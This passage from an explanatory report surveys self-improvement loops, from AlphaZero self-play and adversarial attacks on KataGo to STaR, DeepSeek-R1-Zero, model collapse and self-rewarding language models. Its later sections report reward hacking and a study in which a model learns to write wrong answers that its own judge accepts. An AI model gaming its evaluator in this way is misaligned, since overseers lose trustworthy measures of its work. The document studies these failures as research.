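Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A beginner that always plays a champion loses every game, so the results show little about which moves were better. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, faced this problem when they trained a new network against a strong Go program, and had to start with the program's early, weak versions and raise the difficulty in stages. AlphaZero gets this progression automatically, because its opponent improves whenever it does.

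The third advantage is that games can be generated quickly. DeepMind generated more than 1,300 chess games a second using 5,000 specialised chips, and used only 64 chips to train the networks. The short training times in the table therefore depended on a very large amount of computing. The same number of experiments on physical robots, for example, would take far longer.

### What a fixed network can learn

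The loop changes the weights of a network whose size stays fixed, and that size limits how strong the player can become. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, measured this limit on Connect Four and Pentago, two games small enough to compare the trained players with perfect or nearly perfect play. For a network of a given size, extra training helped less and less until strength reached a ceiling. The ceiling rose with the number of weights, N:

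strength ∝ N^0.88 in Connect Four, and N^0.87 in Pentago

The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds in a game between them. Doubling the number of weights in a player multiplies its odds by about 1.84, so the larger player should score about 65 per cent against the smaller one. In Connect Four, this trend held until the players were within 10 Elo points of perfect play.

When Neumann and Gros instead chose the best network size for each compute budget, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55 in both games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, had found a steeper relationship in Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and each run followed an S-shaped curve up to a plateau. The strength of the best model at each level of compute rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in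 compute, until it reached perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. Neumann and Gros don't know why the results differ, but they suggest that the reason may be the choice of games or that Jones also made the networks deeper.

On either estimate, returns diminish quickly. If going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds 500 points, the next 500 points require going from 10 units to 100. The loop also can't enlarge its own network when it reaches a plateau. DeepMind's researchers doubled AlphaGo Zero's network themselves, from 20 blocks of layers to 40, for the 40-day run.

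Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that larger networks made Oware and Checkers players stronger only up to a point, beyond which the players became weaker. Games of both kinds tend to end in a fairly small set of positions, so late positions appear unusually often in the training data. The largest networks predicted these positions better but the more important early positions worse. In Oware, they had not reached perfect play, since players trained with different settings were stronger. The mix of positions in the self-play data can therefore limit a player's strength even when its network has the capacity to learn more.

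### The blind spot in KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learns by AlphaZero-style self-play. Wang and colleagues froze its weights and trained opponents solely to beat it. These opponents could run KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not access its weights.

The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. This opponent won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and its training took 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo's. Wang's group prevented this with a hand-written rule about passing, and the opponent then lost all 1,000 test games.

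A second opponent, trained with about 14 per cent of KataGo's compute, gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This opponent won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is well beyond human strength. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet human amateurs can beat the opponent, which plays Go badly apart from this one trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

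Elo ratings can't reveal a weakness like this because they are based on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will usually beat C. Here the amateurs beat the opponent, the opponent beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. Self-play missed the weakness because both players had the same blind spot, so neither exploited it. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate attack on a replica of AlphaZero, which won 90 per cent of games when the replica played without search and 65 per cent when the replica searched 800 positions per move.

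In December 2022 KataGo's developers added self-play games that started from ring positions, at first 0.08 per cent of the total. The original attack soon stopped working, but it began winning again after Wang's group trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. The table gives the win rates of opponents trained against each repaired program.

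| Program under attack | Win rate of the new opponent | Positions searched per move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo with ring positions added, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same approach, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same approach with more positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A new program with a different architecture, a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

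The repairs made attacks harder, especially when the program searched more. One new opponent won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. None of the repaired programs withstood every new attack, however. Tseng and colleagues found a different trick against the December 2023 version, which makes KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. An attack using this trick won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

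Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. Training on its own games explains why KataGo never learned to defend the ring. It doesn't fully explain why the repairs failed, since they supplied many examples of the missing positions. KataGo learned to handle those examples but not variations on them that people find easy, so part of the problem must be how the network generalises. Training against a far wider range of opponents might still work, but it would take a lot of compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them.

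### A learning algorithm that never changed

People wrote AlphaZero's loss function and search, and chose the number of search passes, the network size and the schedule for reducing the size of each weight update. AlphaZero could not alter any of these. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for all three games, except that they adjusted the amount of random noise, which makes the program try unusual moves, to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

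They also trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well. Mastering chess therefore gave AlphaZero no head start in shogi and did not make it a faster learner. The method worked in all three games because its designers had made it general. Researchers later built systems, such as DiscoRL, that search for the learning rule itself.

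AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm from its first random moves until it beat champion programs. A feedback loop can therefore take a system from no skill to far beyond human level without improving how the system learns.

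## A language model trained on its own checked solutions: from STaR to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Language models have a counterpart to AlphaZero's loop. A model generates solutions, and developers train it on the ones that pass a check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a maths problem or a set of tests for a program.

### STaR: keep the reasoning that reaches the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this loop, called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They had thousands of questions with answers, but only a handful of examples that showed the reasoning. Each round had four steps.

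1. The model reads the worked examples and a question, then writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the known one and discards the attempt if they differ.
3. Where the model failed, it tries again with the correct answer as a hint. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, it joins the dataset without the hint, as though the model had needed none.
4. The researchers train the original GPT-J on everything kept in this round. The resulting model makes the attempts in the next round.

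Step 4 always starts from the original weights, to avoid overfitting. Each round therefore builds on earlier ones only through the dataset, which grows as the model solves more of the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a test of everyday reasoning and a test of school maths.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J with worked examples in its context | 36.6 | 3.1 |
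| GPT-J trained to give answers without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger scored 73.0 on CommonsenseQA after training on the answers alone, so STaR nearly made up for the difference in size. These scores are now out of date, since GPT-4 solved nearly all of the GSM8K problems in tests by Huang's group.

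STaR's experiment with addition shows more clearly how one round of training can prepare the model for the next. At first, GPT-J got fewer than 1 per cent of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. Without hints, it learned in stages, doing badly at sums of a given length until it could do sums one digit shorter. With hints, it got 32 per cent of two-digit sums right after one round. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5 per cent of one- to five-digit sums right. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never trained on.

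The program in step 2 checks only the final answer. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so a random guess is right a fifth of the time, and the faulty reasoning behind a lucky guess enters the dataset. Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more correct answers by making the model's sampling more random, but this produced worse models because more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning.

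### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: score each attempt against its group

STaR discards failed attempts, but reinforcement learning can also use them, by making similar attempts less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on a large scale to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual first stage, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions.

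For each question the model writes 16 attempts. Simple rules then score them. An attempt earns a reward for a correct answer, which a program checks against the known answer or by running test cases, and another for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer in the required format. The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

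The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits how far an attempt's advantage can push its probability in one update. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and every attempt follows the format, the formula gives these advantages:

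| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. The same advantage applies to every step of an attempt, so if an attempt contains a faulty step but reaches the correct answer, training reinforces that step too.

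DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. During training, the model's average single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer among several samples raised the score to 86.7 per cent. Both of the later scores are well above the average human competitor's.

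The model's answers grew much longer during training, although the training didn't directly reward length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and the score jumped. The trained model therefore uses far more compute per question than the base model, which accounts for part of the difference between their scores of 77.9 and 15.6.

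DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. It also trained the model on writing and general questions, using another model to score the answers because no rule could check them. DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of that stage, because longer use risked reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well without being good.

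### Where the new information comes from

In both loops the model writes the candidate solutions, including their reasoning, and a verifier selects among them. Each verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, so the 5.3 million verdicts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training amount to less than a megabyte. Apart from the questions, the training received no other outside information about what counts as a correct solution. Yang and colleagues still count such loops as self-improvement, because their definition allows outside verifiers as long as the loop runs without people.

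A system can learn something new even from this little outside information. AlphaGo Zero had even fewer game results to learn from in its first run, but its search often found better moves than its network had suggested. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no such search, so its training could only select among solutions the model happened to write.

Take a problem that a model solves in 5 per cent of its samples. If p is the chance of success in one try, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

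1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This gives 5 per cent for one try, 56 per cent for a group of 16 and 99.4 per cent for 100 tries. If training raises p to 50 per cent, a single try succeeds ten times as often, but the figure for 100 tries rises only from 99.4 to almost exactly 100. The training greatly helps a user who asks once, but hardly helps someone who can make 100 tries and recognise the right answer.

A problem the model never solves gives no training signal. Every attempt in the group earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero, as the first row of the table shows. STaR without hints also keeps nothing from such a problem. Repeating the round doesn't help unless training on other problems has made this one solvable. A problem the model solves very rarely is nearly as useless in practice. If the success rate p is one in 10,000, a group of 16 attempts contains a success about once in 600 visits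 to the problem, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training went through its question set less than twice.

The signal also fades once the model has mastered a problem. At p = 99 per cent, all 16 attempts are correct in about 85 per cent of groups, and those groups provide no training signal. So on a fixed set of problems, the loop can compound for a while as early successes make further ones easier to find, but later one problem after another stops providing a signal.

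### The generation-verification gap and "sharpening"

How much a round of selection can add depends on how well the verifier tells good answers from bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w_g]) − J(f)

J(f) is the average quality of the answers that model f generates, measured here by accuracy. f[w_g] stands for the same answers after verifier g has filtered or reweighted them. The gap is the gain from this selection, before any training. Training the model to produce the selected answers directly can then lose some of that gain.

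A perfect verifier accepts only correct answers, so if a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, its accepted answers are 95 percentage points more accurate than its answers overall. This gap is much smaller when a model judges its own answers. Qwen-1.5 7B got 53.2 per cent of its GSM8K samples right, and the samples it rated highest were right 60.6 per cent of the time, a gap of 7.4 points.

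Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer can't recognise it either. For the largest Qwen-2 model, the gap was 0.3 points or less. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model got 8.8 per cent right, and selection by its own judgement raised this to 25.8 per cent, but models with 7 billion weights or fewer gained nothing. An ordinary program could check all the sudoku solutions, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

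The filter multiplies the probability of each possible answer y to a question x by a weight w, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of y ∝ f(y | x) × w(x, y)

With a perfect verifier, w is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Multiplying by w can shift probability towards correct answers the model already produces, but an answer with zero probability stays at zero. The "sharpening" account builds on this idea, describing self-improvement as concentrating a model's probability on good answers it could already give. Audrey Huang and colleagues, who named the mechanism, studied a version in which an answer's score is the probability the model gives it. According to Song and colleagues, Huang's team proved that training on filtered answers is optimal in this version under certain conditions on coverage, meaning how well the model's samples already cover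 the good answers.

However, the formula describes the target for a single question. Training changes weights that the model uses for every question, so practice on one problem can raise the chance of solving another. For example, training GPT-J on shorter sums helped it solve longer ones.

Song and colleagues also ran the loop repeatedly, with four Qwen-1.5 models judging their own answers to GSM8K problems. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The number of problems the smallest model solved in at least one of many tries fell. It did not fall when they checked the model's answers against the true ones, but it did when a 72-billion-weight model checked them, because the larger model also accepted some wrong answers and training concentrated on those.

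### Does the training add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the sharpening account in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers with their base models, giving each model up to 1,024 tries per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If training adds abilities, the trained model should still be ahead when k is large.

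The trained models solved more problems in one try, but the base models generally overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems in 128 tries than its trained version. The next table shows a single run, in which the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

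| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Test problems, 1 try | Test problems, 256 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise a model's average score while lowering its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many tries. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 per cent of tries. If training raises the first to 90 per cent and drops the second to zero, the average score on a single try rises from 5 to 45 per cent, but the expected share of problems solved within 100 tries falls from 99 to 50 per cent.

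The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed. A model that tries often enough can guess a numerical answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school maths questions.

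The claim that training narrows a model's range is less well supported. The researchers also compared six learning algorithms after a shorter period of training. Given 256 tries on the same test problems, three of them scored slightly higher than the base model (69.2, 69.2 and 69.7 per cent, against 69.1). On an easier test, MATH500, all six scored higher than the base model. These differences amount to a few problems, so the shorter runs are most fairly described as showing no change. The drop to 63.9 per cent came with longer training, as the score on the training problems rose far above the score on new ones, so overfitting may be part of the cause. Song's loop with true answers, which showed no narrowing, ran for only a few rounds on easier problems.

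Researchers at NVIDIA responded in May 2025 with ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"). They trained a small model for much longer than was usual, on a wider mix of tasks, and reported that it solved problems on which its base model had failed every time. Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training could have this effect; they had trained for 450 steps, compared with DeepSeek's 10,400. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) supports ProRL's finding. A curriculum presents problems in an order, usually from easy to hard, which could keep more of them at a difficulty where some attempts succeed and others fail.

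Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.8, so it completes the task about once in 70,000 tries. If training raises the probability to 0.99 per step, the model completes the task 60 per cent of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, yet no practical number of tries would have shown that the base model could do the whole task. Yue's results are good evidence that ordinary training runs on short problems mostly make existing solutions more reliable. They are much weaker evidence about long tasks, where finishing at all depends on reliability.

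### Models that invent their own problems

STaR and DeepSeek-R1-Zero both need people to supply the problems. In what Chen and colleagues call the "zero-data" form of self-play, the model writes the problems as well as solving them. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both from 2025, use this form, starting from a base model without a problem set.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes a third system, built at Carnegie Mellon University, that shows how such a loop works. People supply one prompt that names a topic. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a problem, and another, the solver, attempts it several times. In arithmetic and algebra, the solver earns a reward for each attempt that gives the most common answer. In programming, the proposer also writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes. The proposer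 earns a reward only for problems of medium difficulty, meaning that some but not all of the solver's attempts agree or, in programming, that its program passes some but not all of the tests.

In one run, the proposer produced 563 + 247 − 189 at the start and 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 after 20 steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on separate tests for models with 3 billion weights.

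| Version | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Solver rewarded only for the right format | 82.6 | 55.3 | not run |
| Proposer never updated | 93.4 | 56.3 | 34.3 |
| Proposer updated every 5 steps | 94.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 |

The improvement in multiplication looks solid. In algebra, though, the solver gained 11 of the 16 points even when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. The algebra test had only 100 questions, so the remaining difference is about five questions. Song and colleagues had found the same problem in their own loop, where some models improved by more than selection could explain because they had learned the format the test required.

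A proposer that kept its original weights produced nine tenths of the full gain in multiplication and about three quarters in algebra, so training the proposer to ask better questions added little in those subjects. Training it mattered more in programming, where the fixed proposer produced only a third of the gain. But the programming gain nearly disappeared when the proposer was updated every ten steps instead of every five, which left the score at 32.4.

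Each figure is the average, over three runs, of the best test score the run reached within 100 steps. This somewhat overstates the results, because a run whose score later fell would still be counted at its best. The figures also don't establish that the gains would continue. The closest round-by-round evidence comes from Song's loops, in which a model judged its own answers to a fixed set of problems and stopped improving after two or three rounds.

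A majority vote can also reward a mistake that most attempts share. In its published answer to the harder sum above, the solver rounded 384 ÷ 104 down to 3 and got 235, when the right answer is about 235.7. If most of its attempts round down, training will reinforce the error. Absolute Zero avoids the vote by keeping to fields such as programming, where running code can check the answer.

### What limits the loop, and what loosens the limits

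The base model must sometimes solve problems correctly before training can select its correct solutions. GPT-2, which is weaker than GPT-J, could not start the STaR loop even in arithmetic. Yue and colleagues suggest that this reliance on the base model explains why language models don't improve as freely as Go programs. There are vastly more possible texts than Go moves, so a model starting from random weights would almost never write a correct solution. Earlier training makes success possible, but it also keeps the model's attempts close to the kinds of solution it already knows, because most texts outside that range are nonsense and earn no reward.

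A stronger teacher raises this limit. When Yue's group tested a 7-billion-weight model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, it solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. STaR's hints have a similar but smaller effect, because they let the model work backwards from an answer it could not find. A model trained on its own solutions also has a lot of room to improve below the limit. After 450 training steps, one such model from Yue's group solved 28.3 per cent of the test problems in one try, while its base model could solve 69.1 per cent in 256 tries.

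The model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves, so as it improves, its developers need harder problems that it still solves some of the time. One way to get them is to have a model write them during training. When the Carnegie Mellon group instead had the model write 6,400 arithmetic problems in advance, with instructions to vary the difficulty, the problems were less diverse and the solver learned less than when the proposer wrote them one at a time.

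The verifier determines which tasks can enter the loop. Chen and colleagues' survey reports that self-improvement is strongest where the check is most reliable, with formal proof checkers the most reliable and a model's opinion of its own work the least. Combining imperfect checks helps a little. For the largest Qwen-2 model on GSM8K, no single method of self-checking gave a gap above 2.5 points, but requiring an answer to pass three of them gave 3.7. A proof checker does better than any of these because it examines every step, and so rejects the lucky guesses that got into STaR's dataset. No such checker exists for essays, advice or the choice of a research question, so the developer has to rely on people or on another model's judgement.

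## A model trained on outputs that nothing outside it has checked

A developer who has no proof checker or answer key can still train a model on its own writing, either by using all of it or by letting the model choose what to keep. Unfiltered training can happen by accident, because developers collect training data from the web and models now write some of the text there.

### Model collapse in a small language model

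*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) studied unfiltered training with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights. The researchers first trained the model on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 more tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on this dataset, had it write another, and continued to a ninth generation. They tested every generation on real Wikipedia text.

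The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles cut it from 115 to 34. The paper reports a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when later generations were trained only on generated text. This could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points, but the second fits the starting figure of 34 better. On either reading, the later generations still predicted the articles much better than the model had before any training on wikitext2. In a second version of the experiment, each generation's data included a random 10 per cent of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly.

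Rare content disappears first, which Shumailov and colleagues call early model collapse. In late collapse, the outputs vary little and bear little resemblance to the original data. In their experiments, later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some text that it would hardly ever have produced, because each generation was trained on the mistakes of the one before. Given a passage about English church towers, the first model continued with architecture, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

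Generating the text with beam search probably made the loss worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuations instead of sampling from everything the model might write, so it leaves out rare phrases even if the model has learned them perfectly.

### The simplest case

Rare words can disappear even when a model learns word frequencies without error. Suppose a word makes up one in every M tokens, and a model writes M tokens for its successor. The probability that the word is missing from those tokens is (1 − 1/M)ᴹ, or about 37 per cent. If it is missing, a successor that only counts words gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back.

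In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) worked out how long this takes. By their bounds, a word that occurs 100 times in a large corpus has a 63 to 95 per cent chance of surviving 100 rounds, while a word that occurs five times has a 5 to 14 per cent chance.

The loss of variety is easiest to derive for a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². Each round has two steps.

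1. Draw M samples, x₁ to x_M, from the current curve.
2. Fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make these samples most probable. The new mean is the samples' average, x̄, and the new variance is s² = (1/M) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

The sum in the second step can be rewritten as

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − M(x̄ − μ)²

The expected value of the first term on the right is Mσ². The average x̄ has variance σ²/M, so the expected value of the second term is σ². Therefore

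E[s²] = (Mσ² − σ²)/M = σ²(1 − 1/M)

The samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted curve comes out slightly too narrow. The next round starts from this narrower curve, and after t rounds the expected variance is

σ²(1 − 1/M)ᵗ ≈ σ²e^(−t/M)

With M = 100, on average over many runs, 90 per cent of the variance is left after 10 rounds, 37 per cent after 100 and less than 1 per cent after 500. A few runs with unusually high variance raise these averages. The median run keeps only about 13 per cent after 100 rounds.

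Statisticians often divide by M − 1 instead of M, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues used this formula in their theorem, and the variance still fell to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeating this tends to shrink the variance. For example, a rise of 50 per cent followed by a fall of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the original. With M = 100, the median run has about 36 per cent of its original variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very high variance keep the average at 100 per cent.

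Suresh and colleagues found that collapse of this kind takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round, so it is slow when samples are plentiful. With a million samples per round, ten rounds of the maximum-likelihood version remove about 0.001 per cent of the expected variance. The derivation therefore explains why variety falls, but it probably doesn't explain why OPT-125m deteriorated within nine generations. Shumailov and colleagues name two other sources of error, a model that can't represent the data exactly and a training method that doesn't find the best weights, and neither goes away with more samples.

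### Replacing the data or adding to it

In the derivation, each generation trains only on its predecessor's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that data on the web accumulate instead. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on a collection of children's stories. In each round, a model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original, and they trained a fresh model either on the new set alone or on the original stories plus every set generated so far. The error on test stories rose from round to round when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

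An accumulating dataset also gets bigger, which could have explained the difference. To check, the researchers trained models on synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate but left out the original data. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a linear relationship to noisy data. Let c be the error of a model fitted to the real data alone. After n rounds,

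error with replaced data = c × n

error with accumulated data = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < c × π²/6 ≈ 1.64c

After ten rounds, the first error is 10c and the second is 1.55c. The second is smaller because the batch from round i makes up 1/i of the data when it enters, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

This proof assumes that the pool keeps every batch, that the batches are equal in size, and that a linear model is the right kind of model for the data. But in the group's experiment with an image generator trained on faces, error still rose when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when new data replaced old, and the pictures lost details such as glasses. Even where the result holds, accumulating data only limits the damage, since every later model in the regression is worse than the first.

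Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, also used a normal distribution, but each new batch could mix real and generated samples, without labels to tell them apart. If nobody discards old data, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the original, where n is the number of real samples at the start. For n = 100, that is 98 per cent. If every batch also contains a fixed share of new real data, however small, the fitted curve converges on the true one.

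The share may even shrink towards zero, as long as it does so slowly. With equal batches, the fit converges on the truth exactly when

Σ (real share in round t)/t = ∞

A share that falls like 1/ln t satisfies this, but one that falls like 1/√t doesn't. Convergence can still be very slow. As long as less than half of each batch is generated, the error in the mean shrinks as fast as it would with real data alone. Above half, it shrinks more and more slowly, so identifying and removing generated text would still be useful.

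*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser's bound, since an error can stay bounded and still stop falling. Part of the dispute is over the word "collapse", for which Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted at least four meanings in the literature. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of a simplified network can instead converge on a stable, well-structured dataset, though it leaves open whether the same happens in the nonlinear networks that developers use.

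### What a filter adds and removes

All these loops copy data without selecting for quality. To see what selection changes, suppose the bell curve describes the quality of a model's answers, with standard deviation σ. The model writes a very large number of answers, a verifier keeps the better half, and training fits a new curve to that half.

The average quality rises by 0.80σ in the first round, but the standard deviation falls to 0.60σ. The second round therefore adds only 0.48σ and the third 0.29σ, and the total gain never passes about 2σ. Unlike copying, filtering moves the average in a consistent direction, but it also reduces variety much faster.

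This calculation assumes that the verifier ranks every answer correctly, which is too optimistic whenever a model does the ranking. It also assumes that training only reproduces the selected answers. That is too pessimistic for real models, because practice on one problem can help with another, as GPT-J's practice on short sums did.

### Models that reward themselves

Weizhe Yuan and colleagues proposed replacing the outside check with the model's own judgement in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). The model writes several answers to a prompt, then is prompted to score each one. Training raises the probability of the high-scoring answers relative to the low-scoring ones, and the resulting model writes and scores the answers in the next round. Because the same weights are used for both tasks, the model's judging can improve along with its writing, which would make the next round's training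 signal better. Its judging can also get worse, or stay the same while the model learns to write whatever scores well.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested which of these happens in a loop of this type. A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems from GSM8K. It judged them without seeing the correct answers, and was then trained to favour an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected. Zhou repeated this once and kept a hidden answer key that was not used in training. Zhou also deliberately kept the model's accuracy low, using instructions that stopped it from reasoning at length before it answered.

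| Measured on 1,319 test problems | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers accepted, in one of the three runs | 65% | 91% |

The model had learned to write wrong answers that its judge was more likely to accept. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and tidily presented, but contained arithmetic errors. Judges from other model families also accepted many of them, so their acceptance did not depend on a quirk of one judge.

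The size of this effect depends on how often the model is wrong. If A is its accuracy, then

acceptance rate = A × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − A) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

The acceptance rate can therefore exceed the accuracy, A, by at most 1 − A. At an accuracy of 20 per cent the limit is 80 points, and Zhou measured a gap of about 74. In a run where the model could reason first, its accuracy started at 84 per cent and the gap was only 9 points. This is a problem for using self-judgement to extend a model's abilities, because the model's judgement is easiest to exploit on the problems it mostly gets wrong.

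When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma model, the failure did not always recur. The judge's acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and hardly moved in the other two. The flat accuracy was also partly due to the short training run. Replacing the judge's verdicts with the real answer key removed the inflation but raised accuracy by only 3 points, so the model would have learned little from this run with any reward.

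The judge still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. It could solve 93 per cent of the problems by itself, so seeing a proposed answer had evidently swayed it. For the training reward, Zhou then used a stricter version in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. With this version, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy remained flat.

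That 93 per cent overstates how well the remedy would work on harder problems. The judge was far better at solving the problems than the model it was judging, because only that model had to answer without showing its working. On programming problems, the smallest judge became less reliable when it wrote its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), an audit of papers on recursive self-improvement, uses Zhou's result to show how a loop's own score can diverge from the truth. It describes a similar problem in MASS, a system in which one model acts as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Scores from model judges rose, but scores on two sets of tasks with executable tests stayed flat.

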